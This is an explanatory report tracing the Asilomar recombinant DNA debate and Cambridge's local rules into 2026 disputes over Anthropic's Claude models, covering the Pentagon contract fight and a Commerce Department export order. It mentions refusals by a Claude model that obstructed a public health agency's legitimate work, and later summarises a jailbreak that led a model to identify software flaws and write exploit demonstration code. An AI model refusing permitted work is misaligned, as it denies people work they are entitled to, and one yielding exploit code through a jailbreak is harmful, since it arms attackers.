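The scientists disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the pause to end without categorical restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, got members of one working group to admit that they had little experience with dangerous germs. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, argued for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

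On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, described the lawsuits they might face, and suggested that the secretary of labor might set the rules. Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day, they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson, opposed the final statement.

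The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, says that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It sets out four levels:

| Estimated risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be tiny | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
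| Low | New organisms that seem no more harmful or harder to treat | Staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | An organism that could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | An organism that could do severe damage | Air locks, showers, treated waste and exhaust, rigorously tested bacteria |

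The statement ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. It also said that early risk estimates would be largely intuitive, so protection should start strict and change as knowledge improved. Berg (1995) later acknowledged that the conference had little data to base a scientific judgment on.

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set physical containment levels from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (a sealed laboratory for the worst hazards), and used a separate scale to rank how thoroughly scientists had disabled the bacteria. They were conditions on research grants, so they did not bind private companies.

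### Cambridge decides for itself

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. In June 1976 a local weekly ran a cover story about the dispute, and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He knew little about biology, but he had spent years fighting the universities and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) credits him with turning a question of national research policy into one of city public health. Vellucci's supporters lived near factories and were used to other people deciding what went in next door.

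The city council held two crowded hearings, the first on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory far from any city. He talked about sewers overflowing into the Charles River, where he had seen millions of dead fish as a boy. He also warned, as Time reported, that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

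On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council relied on the old power of Massachusetts towns to remove or prevent threats to public health. The pause lasted seven months, but it mostly affected MIT because Harvard's laboratory was not ready.

The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, chaired by a former mayor, Daniel Hayes. Its eight members included clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders and a sociologist. They worked like a jury, hearing 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberating for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

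In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that scientists on both sides praised its work. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, admired the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had one reservation. The board wanted weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment, and he thought that much protection would be enough for P4 work. Hayes replied that the condition added caution without much trouble for researchers.

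Vellucci still wanted a complete ban, but the council rejected it on 7 February and then passed the board's recommendations 9 to 0. Vellucci filed an affidavit to explain his vote. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who had steered the measure through, said that scientists barred from their laboratories would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

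The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the NIH's grant conditions into local law and added these requirements:

- Every institution had to write a safety manual, train its staff, and include a technician and an outside community member on its own safety committee.
- Laboratories had to test altered bacteria for antibiotic resistance, try to detect them in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
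- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed more protection than a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories.

The ordinance made scientists' work harder. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist and Asilomar organiser, complained that it banned work the NIH allowed. Until Harvard's laboratory opened, its researchers had to borrow space at MIT or further away. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took some important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home.

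### Why Congress never passed a law

In early 1977 most people expected federal legislation. That March, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over several years, some of which would have covered private companies, but none passed.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) expressed suspicion of the campaign and pointed out that scientists' assurances had often been wrong. It also quoted Ursula Goodenough, a Harvard biologist who had dropped out of the debate because junior staff were "feeling very pressured". So fewer scientists may have been convinced than their apparent agreement suggested.

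But scientists also had better evidence by then. In 1977, scientists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the main laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing a dangerous gut infection. By the end of the decade, scientists could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. Altered bacteria generally competed poorly with ordinary ones, and similar exchanges of genes seemed to happen in nature. The existence of the NIH committee also reassured Congress that someone was already overseeing the research.

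The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. The change roughly matched the Asilomar statement, which had predicted that some of the hazards would prove less serious than people feared. Caution was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975, although Watson and other opponents could fairly reply that the delay had protected against a danger that didn't exist. It inconvenienced the field for a few years.

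### How the companies came to like the rules

American companies were soon using recombinant DNA to make medicines, and some moved to avoid local rules. Genentech chose an industrial suburb of San Francisco partly because of the protests in Berkeley. Even so, Cambridge did not lose all of its biotechnology business.

Biogen still chose Cambridge when it was looking for an American site in 1980. Its scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and an executive wrote that "the battle" was over in Cambridge, while neighbouring towns were uncertain. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped to negotiate a new one. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but not a full public review of its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions on a building that the city might later shut.

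A rival, the Genetics Institute, had trouble opening in places without rules. In early 1981 it tried Somerville, next door to Cambridge. Two hundred Somerville residents came to a meeting, and officials considered a complete ban. The company then met organised opposition in Boston, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

Scheffler found that banks and landlords later asked the city for proof that companies had its approval, and that the industry's lobby promoted ordinances modelled on Cambridge's. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. The area's universities are probably the main reason for the cluster, and California's industry did very well with looser rules. Still, the Cambridge case is good evidence that strict rules don't have to drive an industry away if they are clear and unlikely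 to change.

### What made the fear fade

Cambridge's council let the research go ahead before the Falmouth conference had met and before most of the reassuring studies existed, so evidence of safety cannot explain its vote. The review board explains it much better, because its members had no grants to lose, had questioned both sides, and had added precautions of their own.

But taking part did not necessarily make people less afraid. When Biogen applied to move in, a former member of the board told the city that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of having a recombinant DNA factory nearby. Somerville's residents were also alarmed in 1981, after years of research without an accident.

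In May 1982 nobody spoke against Biogen's plan to expand in Cambridge. The city had lived with the research for five years by then, and it badly wanted jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci had changed his mind too. According to the head of the Genetics Institute, he promised in private to "roast" the company at its hearing but said that he wanted it in the city. In June a Biogen technician poured five gallons of altered bacteria down a sink. Biogen's president took samples from sewer drains, but the production plant still opened a year later.

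The long absence of visible harm and money probably did the most to calm people. Nuclear power never had the same chance to reassure people after Three Mile Island. The board succeeded in finding terms that let research continue while people were still afraid. Nobody knows how well it would have coped with a technology that proved as dangerous as critics feared.

### What Asilomar left out

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Later critics have argued that by treating the problem as one of laboratory safety, the scientists at Asilomar made themselves the only people qualified to solve it.

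The summary statement does not mention weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. It says little about commercial use except that large-scale applications might cause serious problems. Yet Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic splicing technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976.

The best defence of the narrow agenda is that the scientists barely agreed on containment in three and a half days, and would probably have agreed on nothing if they had also discussed ethics and patents. The Cambridge board set similar limits, calling the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". Its lay members paid more attention than the scientists had to laboratory workers' health and to the neighbours, but they did not automatically ask broader questions.

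Asilomar's omission of weapons is harder to excuse. Diplomats were arguably already dealing with the problem, since a treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the conference. But the Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to Asilomar, secretly ran a huge weapons programme in violation of the treaty. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, one of the things the Berg letter had asked everyone to put off. A voluntary pause among academics could not prevent that work.

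### How AI researchers have used Asilomar

In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers met at Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of AI. It chose the site because of the 1975 conference. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers there to agree on 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. No body enforces the principles as the NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines, by withholding a scientist's grant.

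The same institute's open letter of March 2023 was closer to the Berg letter. It cited the 2017 principles and called for a pause of at least six months in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. No leading developer stopped. The signatories in 1974 were among the leaders of the research and offered to stop their own experiments, while most of those in 2023 were asking others to stop. When AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026, they were responding to incidents that had already happened.

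In 2023, Anthropic based its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Like P1 to P4, they require stricter safeguards for greater danger, in this case from more dangerous models. But Anthropic wrote the rules for itself, whereas in Cambridge residents with no stake in the research helped set the conditions, and the city could close a laboratory that broke them.

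## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the limits on military use

Anyone who buys access to Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, agrees not to use it for certain purposes. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept two of these restrictions. The government then tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal business and from every company that supplies the military, and Anthropic sued.

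### A contract with two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

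Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

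Anthropic had different reasons for each restriction. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. A manufacturer is well placed to make that judgment about its own product. On surveillance, it argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument is about what the law should be, and a software company has no special authority on that question.

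In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was planning to put Claude on a platform called GenAI.mil, and it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He didn't need a new law, because a buyer can set conditions. Every developer that wanted military business would now face the same condition.

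That month American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. An Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation that media reports identified as this one. Defence officials began to doubt they could depend on the model. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the operation's ethics, its legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

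### Two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

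A company that obeys an order under the act gets paid, and the act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays as a result. Wilfully disobeying an order carries up to a year in prison. But the act's routine power is to put federal orders ahead of other customers' orders, which would not have helped Hegseth because the Pentagon already had Claude.

He wanted the same model without two contract terms, which would probably have required the act's largely untested second power. If a future version of Claude had refused military tasks because of its training, he would have had to make Anthropic train a different model. The Pentagon didn't carry out this threat, so the courts never had to decide whether the act allowed this.

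The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the other that it is a danger. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier can be both, and that unreliability is worse in a supplier you depend on. Still, it would be odd to force a company to provide software that you suspect it of sabotaging.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted online that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added that no company doing business with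 the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Agencies with no role in warfare, including the Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator, complied within days. Meanwhile, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

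### Why there were two court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A company excluded under the newer law has 60 days to take its case straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic did so on 9 March, and on the same day went to a San Francisco trial court to challenge the other designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

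| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| When Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Who heard the case | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
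| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military gets vital technology during the U.S. war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

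### Judge Lin's ruling

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The most important claim was that the government had punished it for speaking, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have defeated that claim by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

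The government's lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. They pointed out that Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when the company rejected a contract term.

Lin disagreed, partly because of a four-page memo by Michael that contained the government's entire rationale. Michael wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the company had kept the same restrictions for two years while officials praised its work and gave it security clearances.

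She also relied heavily on the timing, since the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because that statement was also his refusal, and the punishment could have been a response to either. The scale of the punishment is more convincing. A dispute over autonomous weapons might explain why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but it can't explain why the housing regulator had to stop, or why a firm that sells boots to the army could not use Claude for its accounts.

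Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk, which concerns adversaries. Hegseth had left no record of considering milder measures, as the law required, and had not given the company a chance to respond before acting. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She stressed that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

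### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant hidden tampering, such as sabotage or malicious code, whereas Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the word more broadly as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation regardless of the reason.

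Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

However, the court rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The court also wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon had skipped procedures that the 2018 law requires before an exclusion, but the majority called this harmless because following them would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

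Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not cover an American company openly building safety limits into its product. She wrote that a contractor in a dispute with the Pentagon would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

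Henderson's worry seems justified. Anthropic's rivals also train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they manipulate their products too. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If so, the definition does little to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones and leaves the choice largely to the secretary. He must still find a national security risk and conclude that milder measures would not be enough, but the majority deferred heavily to him on both.

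The two courts could both be right about the government's motives. A disagreement over a contract term could explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own work, while anger at public criticism could explain the much wider bans. But the two motives are hard to separate, because the Pentagon relied on Michael's memo for both designations, and Michael complains about the contract and the press in the same paragraph of it.

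### Could Anthropic interfere with an operation?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government offered no evidence for this in Lin's court. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a military system, it can't alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

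The D.C. Circuit majority was more worried that, before delivery, Anthropic could train a future Claude to refuse tasks its contract ruled out, so a weapon system relying on it might "fail to engage". Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

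Restrictions in Claude had blocked some government users. In the best-documented example, from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected bad faith. Still, the example shows that a refusal meant for the general public can obstruct legitimate official work.

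Testing should catch many refusals of this kind, but no test can cover every situation in a war, so there is good reason to be careful with any AI model in a weapon. One reason to treat Anthropic differently is that it had said which lawful uses it opposed, which gave it a motive to train its models to refuse them. But Anthropic had been open about this, and a supplier that states its limits in the contract is easier to plan around than one that keeps them secret.

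### Still unresolved in November

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover every government contractor, let Hegseth bypass the required procedures, departed from the circuit's own due process decisions, and ignored evidence of retaliation. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

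The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

A settlement did not look close either. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said its terms forbade weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). However, RedState's account of the dispute lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

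Lin's order still blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors did for it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), contractors had to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer told them to in writing.

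### Who should answer to whom?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, but nobody elected Amodei. If surveillance law is too weak for AI, Congress can strengthen it. And if every supplier added its own moral limits, soldiers would have to fight under differing company policies.

Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, since the alternative was no exception. But a commander could reasonably object to depending on a phone call to a supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, similarly complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given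 too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Anthropic accepted that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The Pentagon can fairly reply that ending its own purchases wasn't enough, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to it. That could justify an order keeping Claude out of military work, but not punishing contractors for using Claude elsewhere.

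Anthropic's strongest argument is that a company should be able to turn down work it considers dangerous, and explain why, without the state trying to ruin it. Developers know a lot about how their models fail. If the government punishes developers for discussing those failures publicly, officials and voters will hear less about them. A group of 38 people working on AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage this kind of professional debate.

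"All lawful uses" also provides less protection than it seems to. The executive branch initially decides what is lawful, often in secret, and people under surveillance may never learn of it and so never go to court. At one hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

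Anthropic's restrictions also gave the public little protection. The company could not see how the military used Claude or stop a forbidden use, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. Hegseth therefore exaggerated when he spoke of a "veto". Americans worried about surveillance would have been relying on a contract that they couldn't enforce and that Anthropic could change whenever it liked.

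Each side therefore wanted people to trust an institution whose conduct they could not easily check. Congress could improve on both positions by writing limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon no matter which supplier it used, and courts could enforce at least some of them.

The dispute started because Anthropic worried about what its product might do and officials worried about depending on the company. Public fear had little to do with it. When the argument became public, Hegseth appealed to distrust of the technology's owners, saying that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

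### What it cost, and who took the work

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its technical safeguards and the contract's references to existing law and policy would prevent mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to the same standard for classified work, and Google reportedly reached its own classified agreement in the spring.

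In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He also claimed that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it supported AI regulation and did not support Trump. As a competitor, he was not a neutral judge of OpenAI's contract. If OpenAI's description of that contract is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some language about the same two dangers, as long as the law, not the supplier, set the limit.

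Anthropic stood to lose far more than the $200 million agreement. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract that had nothing to do with weapons. The government could put strong pressure on Anthropic through procurement because other companies were afraid of losing their own government business.

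Anthropic forecast those billions while suing the government, and Lin blocked the widest measures within a month. The government's lawyers pointed to reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in its Nasdaq debut, the most any company has raised by going public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but the designation clearly didn't do it serious damage.

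The government still wanted Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that was good at finding security flaws in software. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. But in June, other officials used export controls to put pressure on the company.

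The dispute had little visible effect on Claude. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business to other suppliers. The government had more success in changing the terms of military contracts, since the leading alternative suppliers all accepted some version of lawful use as the standard.

Other developers could conclude that refusing the Pentagon in public is risky, even for a company that can afford good lawyers and win in court. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Developers could also conclude that a large company with plenty of private customers can survive a refusal. A small company that depends on defence contracts probably could not, so it would have more reason to give in quietly.

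The government kept using its supply-chain powers. In December, after new federal restrictions on DeepSeek, the lawyers Howard and Lerman (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* that these powers were an increasingly important tool. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, so it is much closer than Anthropic to the foreign threat that Henderson thought Congress had in mind.

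## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest AI model. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defending software against attack. Three days later, a letter from the US Commerce Department led the company to switch off both models worldwide.

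The Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic was already in court by then, but the Commerce Department acted under a different law and gave a different reason, that hackers could misuse the models. Anthropic had helped create this worry. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company alarmed regulators around the world when it held back an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and claimed that the model could find severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser". The June order came too soon after the launch for voters to have any part in it.

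| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before foreign nationals can use either model, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 but keeps Fable 5 blocked; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
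| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### How a rule about foreigners affected everyone

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too.

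The order worked as a product recall because Anthropic keeps its models' weights on servers it controls and customers use the models over the internet, so it can withdraw a model from every customer in an evening. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials track goods by serial number. That is a good objection to controlling a model that anyone can download, but when a model runs only on a company's servers, the company is the chokepoint.

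The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comment. The department has often sent them to chip companies about customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

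### Is using a model an export?

Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The government used this rule, known as the "deemed export" rule, to apply the order to foreign nationals living in the United States.

Much of the legal dispute is about the word "release". Someone using Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch". In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

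The government could reply that a rival who can use a model can copy it, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using it. But ordinary software poses a similar problem, because an engineer can laboriously work backwards from a program's machine-readable form to its source code, and the export rules still exclude the machine-readable form from deemed exports.

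Rozenshtein raises the narrower possibility that a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, placed controls on the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

The letter cited two legal provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreign national and did not identify any such use. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for such controls.

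In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for the government to have this power, but it doesn't show that Congress had already granted it. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, and Rozenshtein thinks this was because existing controls had not traditionally covered such use.

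On balance, the government had a plausible claim to control the models' weights and a much weaker claim to control ordinary use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Export-control decisions are harder to challenge because they are exempt from the usual law on taking federal agencies to court.

### How serious was the flaw?

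The dispute began with a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Emil Michael of the Pentagon gave a similar account in October. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It does not mention a request to withdraw the model.

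Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It said that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If these tests were sound, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale.

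In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, was asked at a House committee hearing about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. In fairness to Amazon, its investment gave it a financial reason to keep quiet about a flaw in Fable.

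When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers could have thought this and still considered the remaining risk too high, but outsiders can't tell without seeing their evaluation.

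Both sides withheld important facts. The letter did not describe the danger or explain how Anthropic could get the controls lifted. Anthropic only outlined the jailbreak, which is sensible for a security flaw but means readers have to trust the company's account. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the second letter, on 26 June, said Anthropic had made commitments on "protocols and standards and releases" without saying what they were.

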